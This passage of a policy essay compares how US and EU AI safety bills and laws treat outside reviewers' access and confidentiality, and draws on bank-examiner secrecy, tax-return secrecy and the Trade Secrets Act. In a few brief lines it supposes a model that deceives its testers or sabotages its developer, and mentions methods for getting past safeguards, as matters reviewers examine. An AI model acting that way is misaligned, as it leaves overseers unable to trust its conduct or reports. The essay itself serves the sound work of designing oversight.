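In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced an outline for a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a federal minimum that states could exceed, with mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text, so there is time to specify what outside reviewers may see and what confidentiality they would owe in return.

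Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, review each covered developer regularly, and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers but better on auditors' access to information. He added that the access provision was still "a little undercooked" and raised Fourth Amendment problems, in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of business premises and records. Any statute that compels a company to admit reviewers may have to answer this objection, regardless of its confidentiality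 rules.

The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced on November 10 with Republican Mike Lawler, would avoid most questions about outside reviewers by having the government review AI models itself. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His objection applies mainly to testing that draws on classified knowledge of weapons or cyber threats. A reviewer who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework would seldom need such knowledge.

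Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December, lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final bill or whether federal law should override state law. Independent evaluation was among the leading proposals. The disagreement over preemption matters because states are already building their own systems of outside review.

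### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they engage with third parties. The law gives those third parties no right to see anything, but a developer's commitments in its framework are binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. If a company promised in its framework to give outside evaluators a model before release, it could be fined for breaking the promise. Only the state attorney general, not the evaluators, could bring that case.

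CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed some on auditors. Under SB 53, a reviewer who leaks material therefore answers to the developer under whatever contract she signed. SB 53 exempts incident reports and developers' summaries of internal risk from the California Public Records Act, but this protects copies held by the state and has no effect on what a reviewer may do with hers.

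Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on risk from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. This protection was not written for embedded evaluators, who work for another organization, even if they sit beside those employees and read the same files.

California has since moved to regulate reviewers. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. If California makes such reviews mandatory, the registry would be a good place for a confidentiality rule, because the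 state could remove auditors who broke the rule.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules. Private auditors will therefore see unpublished safety evidence, as with the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act.

The federal bill could displace these arrangements before they start. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk disclosure, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the ban refers to obligations on developers, so a state law that punished auditors for leaking might survive even if the state could no longer require the audit. Whether courts would agree is uncertain, particularly if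 a state used secrecy rules to control how audits are done.

New York has the most direct link to bank supervision. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is close to SB 53 but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York put the office that will oversee frontier developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks. Section 36(10) of the state's Banking Law makes the department's examination reports confidential, shields them from subpoena, and lets the superintendent publish them only if doing so would serve justice and the public advantage.

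Section 36(10) covers examinations under the Banking Law, so it would protect AI records held by the same department only if another provision extended it to them. Without such a provision, requests for the office's files would fall under New York's Freedom of Information Law, which has an exemption for trade secrets and for company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. New York could extend the bank rule by amendment, and the department's staff would already know how to apply it.

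### The European duty

The EU AI Act comes closer to putting a statutory confidentiality duty on outside reviewers. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It specifically protects intellectual property, trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

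Two other articles bring in outside experts. Under Article 68, the Commission adopted an implementing regulation in March 2025 that set up a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. The experts must be independent of AI providers, keep what they learn confidential, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of interests. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

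An expert appointed in this way has legally backed access and a confidentiality duty that the developer did not draft. The weak point is that the act contains no fine or prison term for an individual expert who leaks. Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and any punishment would have to come from other EU or national rules, or from the expert's agreement with the Commission.

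The act is tougher on notified bodies, the private organizations that certify some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Article 31 binds their staff to professional secrecy and requires notified bodies to have procedures that hold subcontractors to the same standard. A notified body that violates Article 31 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Notified bodies examine products such as biometric systems, not frontier developers' risk reports, but these rules show that a legislature can impose a statutory confidentiality duty on private AI reviewers and make them liable to fines for breaching it.

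The confidentiality duty will be less certain for many reviewers of frontier models in Europe, because developers choose them. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, generally calls for independent external evaluators to test each new frontier model, with adequate information and resources. Kodama and Chen note a recommendation of at least 20 business days of access before release. Article 78 might cover these evaluators, since they help a developer comply with the act and so could count as "involved in" its application. But a developer would be unwise to rely on that reading, and will probably insist on an NDA as well.

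EU law also limits secrecy. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the 2016 trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. People can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. The act does not require the Commission to publish its experts' evaluations, but signatories of the Code of Practice must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

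Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires security clearances in one narrow case. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with the appropriate clearance may read it. For a private company's trade secrets and source code, the article imposes a confidentiality duty but doesn't require a clearance.

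The table compares the two reviews in the FRONTIER Act with SB 53 and with the EU's rules for experts whom the Commission appoints.

| Text | Reviewer's right of access | Who sets the secrecy terms | Penalty for a reviewer's leak | Protection from public-records requests | What must be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer, for listed purposes | None in the bill; breach of contract | No specific exemption | Summary and redacted report |
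| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | The same, on a continuing basis | Developer, if "narrowly tailored"; Commerce may add rules | Possible loss of the IVO's license; no criminal penalty | Exempt from FOIA at Commerce; state copies follow state law | Summary and redacted report, with official review of disputed redactions |
| California SB 53 (in force) | None | Developer, by contract | None in the act; breach of contract | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries exempt | Developer's framework and reports on new models |
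| EU AI Act, Commission-appointed experts (in force) | Model access, including source code, through the Commission | The act, in Articles 68 and 78 | None in the act for individuals; other EU or national rules | Commercial interests protected unless a public interest overrides them | No duty to publish the evaluation |

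## How are bank examiners and tax officials bound?

None of the AI laws and bills compared above sets a fine or prison term for an individual reviewer who leaks. US bank and tax law both do. Tax secrecy comes from one long statute with its own penalties. For banks, Congress wrote a short criminal provision that protects two kinds of facts, and the supervisory agencies created most of the secrecy rules by regulation.

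### A narrow crime

Under section 1906 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an examiner who discloses the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for its loans, faces up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The section covers nearly every bank in the country, including all federally insured banks and the US branches of foreign banks, but disclosure is a crime only if the examiner examined the bank herself. The ban dates from the 1913 act that created the Federal Reserve. In 1994 Congress replaced the $5,000 cap on the fine with the general federal scale, which now allows up to $100,000 for a crime of this grade.

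Section 1906 applies to any examiner, "public or private", but doesn't define a private examiner. Congress may have had in mind the examiners employed in 1913 by some city clearing houses, which were associations of local banks. Nearly all bank examiners now work for an agency or a Federal Reserve Bank, so the word "private" has little effect today. Still, the wording is a precedent for placing a duty backed by criminal penalties on people who inspect a company's records without working for the government.

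Section 1906 leaves most of an examiner's knowledge unprotected. An examiner who leaked a bank's rating, or her agency's doubts about its management, would not violate it unless she also named a borrower or described collateral. The Trade Secrets Act might still apply to her if she were a federal employee. An AI statute drafted the same way would list particular items, such as training compute and the workings of safeguards. Reviewers would know exactly which disclosures were criminal, but the list would soon be out of date because what developers most want to hide changes with their research.

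An examiner may disclose the protected facts with written permission from the bank's federal regulator or its board of directors, or if a court, Congress or an authorized congressional committee orders her to. The borrower whose name the law protects can neither authorize nor prevent the disclosure.

Congress' *Public Law 95-320* (1978) gave auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) power to audit the bank regulators and extended the crime in section 1906 to them. It also required them to keep their working papers and the agencies' material on agency premises. They could temporarily remove only papers that did not identify a particular customer, bank or bank holding company. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer impose a similar rule about premises on the annual audit, but it creates no criminal duty of confidentiality for the auditors.

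### The regulator owns the examination report

Regulations protect the rest of what examiners learn as confidential supervisory information (CSI), which means examination reports, ratings and related records that bank regulators treat as their own property. In title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 4 contains the rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part 261 those of the Federal Reserve Board, and part 309 those of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the FDIC and Federal Reserve regimes as broadly similar in structure and philosophy.

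The OCC's current rule, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), uses the wider term "non-public OCC information" and makes that information the property of the Comptroller, who heads the agency, even after the OCC sends it to a bank. The bank therefore may not publish its own examination report or even advertise a good rating. For business purposes, it may show the report to its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors. A consultant may see it only after agreeing in writing to obey the ban on disclosure and to use the information only for the contracted work. Anyone else generally needs the OCC's permission.

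The rule also binds former OCC employees indefinitely. A former examiner who receives a subpoena for such information must notify the agency immediately so that it can object in court. If the agency doesn't get the subpoena withdrawn, she may have to appear and respectfully decline to hand over the information.

Outsiders must apply to see a bank's examination reports. A shareholder who wants them for a lawsuit against the bank, for example, must write to the OCC and show that the reports are relevant, that she cannot get suitable evidence elsewhere, and that her need outweighs both the public interest in confidentiality and the burden on the agency. The OCC generally won't consider the request until she has filed her lawsuit. It aims to answer within 60 days, and the Comptroller has sole discretion over the decision. The FDIC requires a written request showing good cause and answers within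 20 working days, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

Courts have said that bank examination records are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because bad news about a bank could start a run on it, and because banks will cooperate more fully with regulators they trust to keep secrets. The fear of a run has no close equivalent in AI, since a developer has no depositors who could withdraw their money in a day. The argument about candor applies better, because a developer that expects to see its answers in the press will probably give shorter ones. But it supports secrecy for raw material and internal discussions more strongly than for a reviewer's conclusions.

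If Congress copied the current bank rule for AI, it would give up much of the public reporting that exists now. METR could not publish its verdict on a risk report without an agency's approval. A developer might even need permission to publish a report it had written for the regulator.

The OCC also restricts examiners' later jobs. Under part 4, a senior examiner with continuing, lead responsibility for a bank may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving the agency. The rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, so she may still join a competitor. The rule would not have satisfied the AI developers in the October talks, who worried that an evaluator would take what she learned to a rival.

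### Why government ownership is a weak basis for punishment

The OCC warns in its rule that anyone who discloses or uses its information without permission may face penalties under 18 U.S.C. 641, the federal law against stealing government property. That law allows up to ten years in prison when the property is worth more than $1,000. The penalties apply only if a court accepts that confidential information in a regulator's files is property.

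Recent cases have made that harder. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a scheme to interfere with a government's regulatory decisions was not a scheme to take its property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a case about a health agency's plans being leaked to investors, the Justice Department told the appeals court that confidential government information must typically have economic value in the government's hands to count as property under two federal fraud laws, and that a related analysis applies to section 641. The court overturned convictions.

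In August 2026 the OCC (2026) proposed deleting the warning about section 641. It cited these cases and a presidential order against making too many regulatory offenses criminal, and said the warning had discouraged banks from making lawful disclosures or even asking for permission. The agency could still refer a leak to the Justice Department but would expect to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* notes that the OCC would keep its civil and administrative powers, and that anyone who traded on leaked information could still be violating the antifraud laws.

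The same weakness would affect an AI law that declared a developer's risk report government property and relied on theft law to punish disclosure. The compute estimate from Anthropic's 2025 pilot report is valuable to Anthropic and its competitors, but the Commerce Department would hold it only as a regulator. A defendant could argue that the department had lost nothing it could have sold. A specific ban on disclosure avoids this argument because the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the information was property.

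### The 2026 proposals on bank secrecy

The proposed change on criminal penalties is part of a wider loosening of CSI rules. The FDIC proposed changes to its rules on June 25, 2026, and the OCC followed on August 3. The Federal Reserve had updated its rules in 2020. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that broad CSI designations hinder coordination and risk-sharing that would make banks safer. Senator Bill Hagerty asked regulators to let banks share CSI confidentially with members of Congress and, under a confidentiality agreement, with third parties who have a legitimate need.

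Under the OCC's proposal, a bank could share CSI without prior approval with six groups:

- its affiliates, such as a parent company
- US-incorporated service providers that need the information for their work
- candidates for senior executive jobs, one at a time for each opening
- up to three possible partners in a merger or similar deal
- US-based lawyers and consultants advising those possible partners
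- trade associations and nonprofits, which would receive anonymized information for aggregated publications or for advocacy on behalf of their members

The OCC would not require a confidentiality agreement from affiliates, whose interests it considers closely aligned with the bank's. Service providers, job candidates, possible merger partners and nonprofits would have to sign one. Each agreement would be between the bank and the recipient, but the OCC could sue to enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. The bank would also have to keep a log of the categories of information it gave to service providers.

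The FDIC would likewise let banks share CSI for business purposes with affiliates, lawyers, auditors and qualifying service providers. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, before a bank signs a definitive merger deal, the FDIC would generally let it share CSI with only three possible partners in five years, while the OCC would allow three for each transaction or series of transactions.

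An AI regulator could use enforceable agreements, as the OCC does, without creating a new crime. If Commerce required every IVO to sign an agreement that the department could enforce, the developer would no longer be the only party able to sue over a leak. The department would still have to decide whether to spend time and money on a lawsuit, and it would probably win only a court order or damages.

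The OCC also proposes to narrow its claim to own information. It would own the information it possesses, and would keep a property interest in information held elsewhere only to the extent that its rules restrict further disclosure. In the OCC's example, a bank writes a business plan for its own purposes and gives the OCC a copy for supervision. The bank's own copy would not be CSI, so the bank could use and share it freely. The OCC's copy would be CSI, and OCC staff could release it only as the rules allow. A document the bank prepared in response to supervision, or one that repeats the OCC's feedback, would still be CSI in the bank's hands. Under similar rules, an AI developer could publish an account of a model's risks that it wrote for its own purposes, while the government kept its copy secret.

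Another change would have the OCC release records at least 25 years old in response to a FOIA request, unless an exemption applied and the agency had good cause to withhold them. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved have left their jobs and competitors could learn little about the bank from the records. An AI law would need different time limits for different kinds of evidence, because estimates of training compute would lose their commercial value well before 25 years had passed, while a method for getting past biological safeguards might stay sensitive that long.

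The OCC saw risks in these changes, warning in its notice that badly controlled disclosure could drive away customers and make banks less willing to speak openly. For now, it rejected letting parent companies pass on CSI as freely as the banks, because it does not supervise the parents and would find it harder to check their compliance. Comments closed on October 5. Two weeks later, *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues* (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026) still described the plan as a proposal. The current rule, including its warning about theft, stays in force until the OCC issues a final one.

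### Keeping the files safe

Regulators are considering letting banks share more, and have promised to be more careful with the information they hold themselves. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive supervisory information and use alternatives such as on-site review. A joint statement distributed by the FDIC commits the agencies to tell affected banks about a potential or confirmed material breach of CSI as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them.

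The records include network diagrams, the results of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) and specific weaknesses in a bank's computer controls, according to American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. Leaking any of these could help someone attack the bank, much as a description of a model's weak safeguards could help someone misuse the model. But Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told American Banker that banks will not be able to sue to enforce the agencies' commitment. It depends on the agencies keeping their word, and in that respect it resembles AI developers' promises about access.

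On-site review leaves fewer copies to steal, but the reviewer may have to work from notes and may not be able to run her own analysis. Those limits seem acceptable for a short description of an exploit, but they could rule out a serious review of thousands of transcripts of a model's behavior unless the developer provided computing equipment on site.

### Privileged documents

Some useful evidence is also hard to share because disclosing it can forfeit legal privilege. A company's confidential communications with its lawyers are usually privileged, so opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand them. But a company that voluntarily shows such a document to an outsider normally loses the privilege against everyone. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have refused to let companies disclose privileged material to the government while withholding it from private plaintiffs.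 Under that rule, a bank that gave its regulator a frank legal memo could have to give it to people suing the bank as well.

In 2006 Congress passed a provision, now at 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), that lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing any privilege they had against everyone else. It covers material submitted to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision. The bank can't assert the privilege against the agency that received the material, but it can still refuse to give the same document to a plaintiff. The provision does not itself require the agency to keep the document secret.

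Banks care which agencies the provision names. The original version did not mention the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which did not exist yet. When the bureau began supervising banks in 2011, the banks' lawyers worried that giving it privileged documents would waive the privilege. The bureau argued that it would not, but Congress settled the matter in 2012 by adding the bureau to the provision's list of agencies.

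Neither private AI reviewers nor the Commerce Department is on that list. The risk of waiver gives Anthropic a good reason to keep privileged material from METR's embedded team. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often run the internal investigation, so the best account of what went wrong may be privileged. A version of section 1828(x) for AI would let a developer show that account to a reviewer without waiving privilege against anyone who might sue. The developer could still refuse to share it, unless the law also required it to.

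A drafter would have to decide whether the protection should cover private reviewers or only a government agency. If it covered any reviewer the developer chose, a company might call a friendly consultant a reviewer in order to share legal advice without losing the privilege. The law could limit this risk by covering only submissions to licensed IVOs.

### Tax information is secret by default

Before 1976, tax returns were classed as public records under US law, though people could inspect them only under rules the president approved. After revelations that the Nixon White House had sought tax information about its opponents, Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code. Returns and return information are now confidential unless the code authorizes a disclosure. The ban on disclosure applies to federal officials, and to state officials and private persons who receive the information under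 many of the exceptions. It continues to apply after they leave their jobs.

"Return information" covers much more than the form a taxpayer files. It includes the person's identity, the sources and amounts of income, whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is auditing or may audit the return, and almost anything else the agency receives or prepares in working out what the person owes. This breadth avoids the problem with section 1906, whose short list misses most of what examiners know. An AI law modeled on section 6103 could define safety evidence as everything a reviewer obtains or prepares during a review, so legislators would not need to predict which details will be sensitive in five years.

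The definition excludes data that nobody could associate with a particular taxpayer, directly or indirectly. In *Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987), the Supreme Court held that deleting a taxpayer's name does not by itself remove the protection. The IRS can publish detailed statistics because they combine millions of returns. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so a table of results "from one developer" might identify the company to anyone who follows the industry. A law that let reviewers publish only anonymous statistics would leave them very little to publish, so it would need an express exception for conclusions about named companies.

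Subsections (c) through (o) of section 6103 contain the main exceptions, each with its own recipients and conditions. A taxpayer can consent to disclosure to anyone she chooses. State tax agencies can receive information to enforce state tax law. Federal prosecutors investigating a nontax crime generally need a judge's order to get a return. The chairs of Congress's tax committees can request returns in writing, but the committee must meet in closed session to receive information that identifies a taxpayer who has not consented. The section has no general exception for disclosures in the public interest, so an official who thinks the public should see a return has no power to release it.

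Section 6103 leaves taxpayers free to publish their own returns. Even if a business posts its complete tax file online, every IRS employee who worked on it remains bound. Under the current bank rule, by contrast, the bank itself may not release the regulator's report. If an AI statute followed the tax model, Anthropic could publish the compute estimate it had redacted at any time, and METR could then discuss it.

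### Outside experts in the tax system

Section 6103(n) lets the IRS give return information to contractors who store or process it, maintain equipment or provide other services for tax administration. Treasury regulations limit these disclosures to what the contractor needs for the work. The contractor must notify its employees in writing of the penalties for misuse, and may pass information to a subcontractor only with the IRS's written authorization. These rules bind contractors and their employees even though they are not federal officials.

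The "other services" can include expert advice. In 2014 the IRS hired a private law firm to help with an audit of Microsoft. Critics objected to letting private lawyers take part in the government's examination of a taxpayer, and in 2019 Congress set limits. The IRS may now give a contractor records it obtained through its examination powers only if the contractor needs them solely to provide expert evaluation and assistance to the agency. Only employees of the IRS or its chief counsel's office may question a witness under oath on the agency's behalf.

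This arrangement comes close to what a government would need for outside AI experts. A biosecurity specialist under contract with an agency could read a developer's test results and advise the agency, and she would face criminal penalties for leaking. The agency would keep the power to demand records. But the specialist would work for the agency, which would decide what to do with her advice, whereas METR publishes its own findings.

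In 2019, Congress added rules for contractors working for other agencies that receive federal tax data. The agency must require each contractor to protect the data, check that it does so by inspecting it at least every three years, and report the findings to the IRS.

### Penalties for leaking, looking and carelessness

Under section 7213 of the tax code, a federal employee or contractor who willfully discloses return information without authorization commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The section sets a maximum fine of $5,000, but the general federal sentencing law allows up to $250,000 for an individual convicted of a felony. A federal employee also loses her job on conviction. The same section makes it a crime to willfully publish return information received through an unauthorized disclosure. Prosecuting a journalist under that clause would raise a serious First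 Amendment question, so a drafter of an AI statute should not assume that courts would enforce a similar clause against everyone who publishes leaked information.

Under Section 7213A, an official or contractor who willfully inspects a tax return without authorization faces up to a year in prison, even if she tells nobody what she saw. The section sets a fine of up to $1,000, but the general sentencing law allows up to $100,000. Congress passed Section 7213A in 1997, months after an appeals court overturned the convictions of an IRS employee who had browsed the files of acquaintances and other people. Prosecutors had used fraud and computer crime laws, which did not cover looking at files out of simple curiosity.

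An inspection offense would address a danger from embedded evaluators, who may have access to systems that contain far more than they need. Someone who opened files on model architecture out of curiosity might take what she learned to her next employer without disclosing a document. But the offense would be hard to draft for a safety review. An IRS employee usually has an assigned case, and a neighbor's return plainly has nothing to do with it, whereas a safety reviewer is supposed to follow unexpected leads. If the law criminalized looking at anything outside a narrow assignment, reviewers would stop at the first ambiguous file, and a developer could narrow the assignment to keep them away from bad news. The offense would be safer if it covered only systems that the reviewer had clear written notice not to enter.

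Section 7431 lets a taxpayer sue when someone knowingly or negligently inspects or discloses her return information in violation of section 6103. If the violator is a federal employee, she sues the United States. If the violator is a contractor or another private person, she sues that person directly. A successful taxpayer recovers the greater of two amounts: $1,000 for each unauthorized act, or her actual damages plus, for willful or grossly negligent conduct, punitive damages. She can also recover the costs of the lawsuit and, in some cases, attorney's fees. A violation that results from a good-faith but mistaken reading of section 6103 creates no liability.

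The $1,000 minimum helps an ordinary taxpayer, who may be unable to put a price on a loss of privacy, but it would matter little to an AI developer. Actual damages are the greater concern, since a leaked training method might cost a developer more than a nonprofit reviewer could pay. The tax law puts that risk on the contractor, whereas the government pays for its own employees' mistakes. If Congress gave AI developers a similar claim, it would have to decide whether to require private reviewers to carry insurance or to cap their liability for negligence. Without either, small organizations might decline the work and leave it to large firms with business ties to the developers.

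### Training, logs and locks

IRS Publication 1075 contains the practical rules for federal, state and local agencies that receive tax information from the IRS. It does not govern the IRS's own staff, and the IRS has separate security rules for its contractors. The requirements below come from the November 2021 edition.

Before employees or contractors see any tax data, their agency must train them in confidentiality and tell them about the penalties in sections 7213, 7213A and 7431. They certify in writing that they understand, and repeat the training and certification every year, so someone who leaks can't easily claim ignorance of the rules. The agency must also run background checks, including fingerprints and local criminal records, on everyone who will have access.

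The agency must track the data from the day it arrives until it is destroyed. Computer systems must record who accessed it, and paper files need at least two barriers between them and an intruder, such as a locked room and a locked cabinet. An agency that discovers a possible unauthorized disclosure must report it immediately, and no later than 24 hours of discovering it, to the IRS and to the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. The IRS inspects agencies on site and can stop sending them data if they fail to protect it.

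These measures do more against theft and careless handling than section 7213 could by itself. A log also helps enforce section 7213A, because it can show that an employee opened a file unrelated to her work. METR chose its own security controls, while an agency that holds tax data must meet the IRS's standards and let the IRS check that it does. The Commerce Department could impose similar requirements on IVOs under its proposed power to write rules for processing sensitive information.

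Some of Publication 1075's controls would fit AI evidence badly if copied directly. Tax returns come in standard forms, and most employees can work inside a fixed computer system. A reviewer testing whether a model would sabotage its developer may need to write new code, run the model for days and compare results with specialists elsewhere. A drafter could use Publication 1075 as a good list of risks to cover, but the new controls would have to leave room for experiments.

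### What the two systems protect

| Rule | What it protects | Whom it binds | Who may permit release | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1906 | Borrowers' names and loan collateral | Examiners, "public or private", and certain government auditors | The bank's federal regulator or its board; courts and Congress can order release | Up to one year in prison, a fine or both |
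| Current OCC rule | Nearly all of the agency's nonpublic records, including examination reports | Current and former staff, banks and other recipients | The OCC; a federal court after the OCC has had a chance to object | Agency action; possible prosecution under other laws |
| Section 6103 of the tax code | Returns and almost everything the IRS gathers or prepares about a person's taxes | Officials, contractors and many other authorized recipients, but not the taxpayer | The taxpayer by consent; officials within the listed exceptions | Up to five years for disclosure and one for inspection; civil damages |

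Tax law is the better model for binding individual reviewers. It explicitly covers contractors, protects a broad class of information and leaves the company free to publish its own material. Bank law adds section 1828(x)'s protection for privileged documents and, if the OCC finalizes its proposal, confidentiality agreements that a regulator can enforce. AI reviewers could use both. Neither system was designed to let reviewers publish their conclusions about a named company, which is the main thing METR and its peers want to do.

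Bank examiners and tax officials also act for a government that can compel people to give them information, an advantage that a secrecy rule cannot supply. A national bank examiner may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Taxpayers must file returns, and the IRS can summon records and witnesses, then ask a court to enforce the summons. The strict confidentiality duties partly make up for giving people no choice about handing over their secrets.

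METR's embedded team can ask Anthropic for a missing file but can't compel the company to produce it. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to a file it reasonably needed, but would rely on the government to enforce that right.

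## Would the Trade Secrets Act cover an outside AI reviewer?

The bank and tax rules each protect one kind of record, but the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, applies across the federal government. Its existing criminal duty of confidentiality would bind some AI reviewers. But that duty depends on a person's job, and it doesn't cover the jobs held by METR's team at Anthropic, which has seen some of the most sensitive safety evidence.

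### The people on the list

The Act began as an 1864 law against leaks by revenue officers. The Supreme Court found in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that Congress had worried mainly about "feckless or corrupt revenue agents". In 1948 Congress merged the 1864 law with two others, on the Tariff Commission and the Commerce Department, and applied the result to every officer and employee of the United States.

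Congress has extended the list three times since then, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Year | New group | Who that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | "Agents" of the Justice Department under the Antitrust Civil Process Act | People the department retains to help enforce antitrust law |
| 1992 | Anyone acting on behalf of the office that oversaw Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | That regulator's contractors as well as its staff |
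| 2002 | Private-sector employees assigned to an agency under chapter 37 of title 5 | Information technology specialists on exchange from companies |

In 2008 Congress replaced the housing office's name in the Act with that of its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. An official U.S. Code text from September 2025 shows no later amendment.

Congress is evidently willing to impose this criminal duty on people outside the civil service, but it has named them group by group. Section 1902, a nearby ban on leaking crop information, covers any "person acting for or on behalf of the United States" or one of its agencies. Section 1905 uses similar words only for the housing agency. A court would probably infer that it does not cover another agency's contractors, because courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. The tax code avoids this problem by naming contractors.

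### What they learned, and how

The Act protects information only if the person received it in the course of government employment or official duties, through an agency's examination or investigation, or from a report or record filed with the agency.

The information must also concern a person's or company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, or its identity, confidential statistics or finances. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read this broad list as covering "practically any commercial or financial data collected by any federal employee from any source", in a passage that the Justice Department's *Reverse FOIA* guide quotes. The compute estimate in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report concerns the company's processes or operations, as does an account of how a safeguard works. Evidence that a model deceived its testers is harder to classify,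 although a prosecutor could argue that the model is part of the company's "apparatus".

Sharing information can be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act even if the information stays within the government. In the 1990s Salome Palomo, an immigration inspector, told a colleague that a customs inspector was under investigation for drug smuggling, knowing that the two were romantically involved. He was convicted and sentenced to two years' probation, including six months of home confinement. He argued that the Act did not cover disclosures between government employees. Dellinger, Keeney and Watson, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, answered that the Act exempts an agency's internal use of information, but that Palomo's tip was not such a use. On that view, a Commerce Department evaluator could discuss a risk report with colleagues working on it, but not with a friend in another office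 who was just curious.

### What a leaker must know

The text of section 1905 doesn't mention intent or expressly limit all its categories to confidential information, so on a literal reading a federal employee could commit a crime by mentioning a company's name. Wallace Wallington, a customs employee, used that reading to challenge the whole statute in *United States v. Wallington*. An old friend who believed she was under investigation over her husband's murder had asked him to look up several people she suspected of drug dealing. He had a search run in a confidential law enforcement database and gave her what it found, including arrest and conviction records. A jury convicted him under section 1905, and the trial court fined him $250 and sentenced him to two years' probation.

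On appeal, Wallington argued that the Act was too broad and too vague to be constitutional. In *United States of America v. Wallace G. Wallington*, Garwood (1989) upheld the Act by reading it narrowly. Under this reading, a disclosure violates the Act only if the information is confidential, at least in the sense that a law, a regulation or the agency's official policy forbids its release, and the employee knows that disclosure is forbidden. The Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, adopts the same knowledge requirement.

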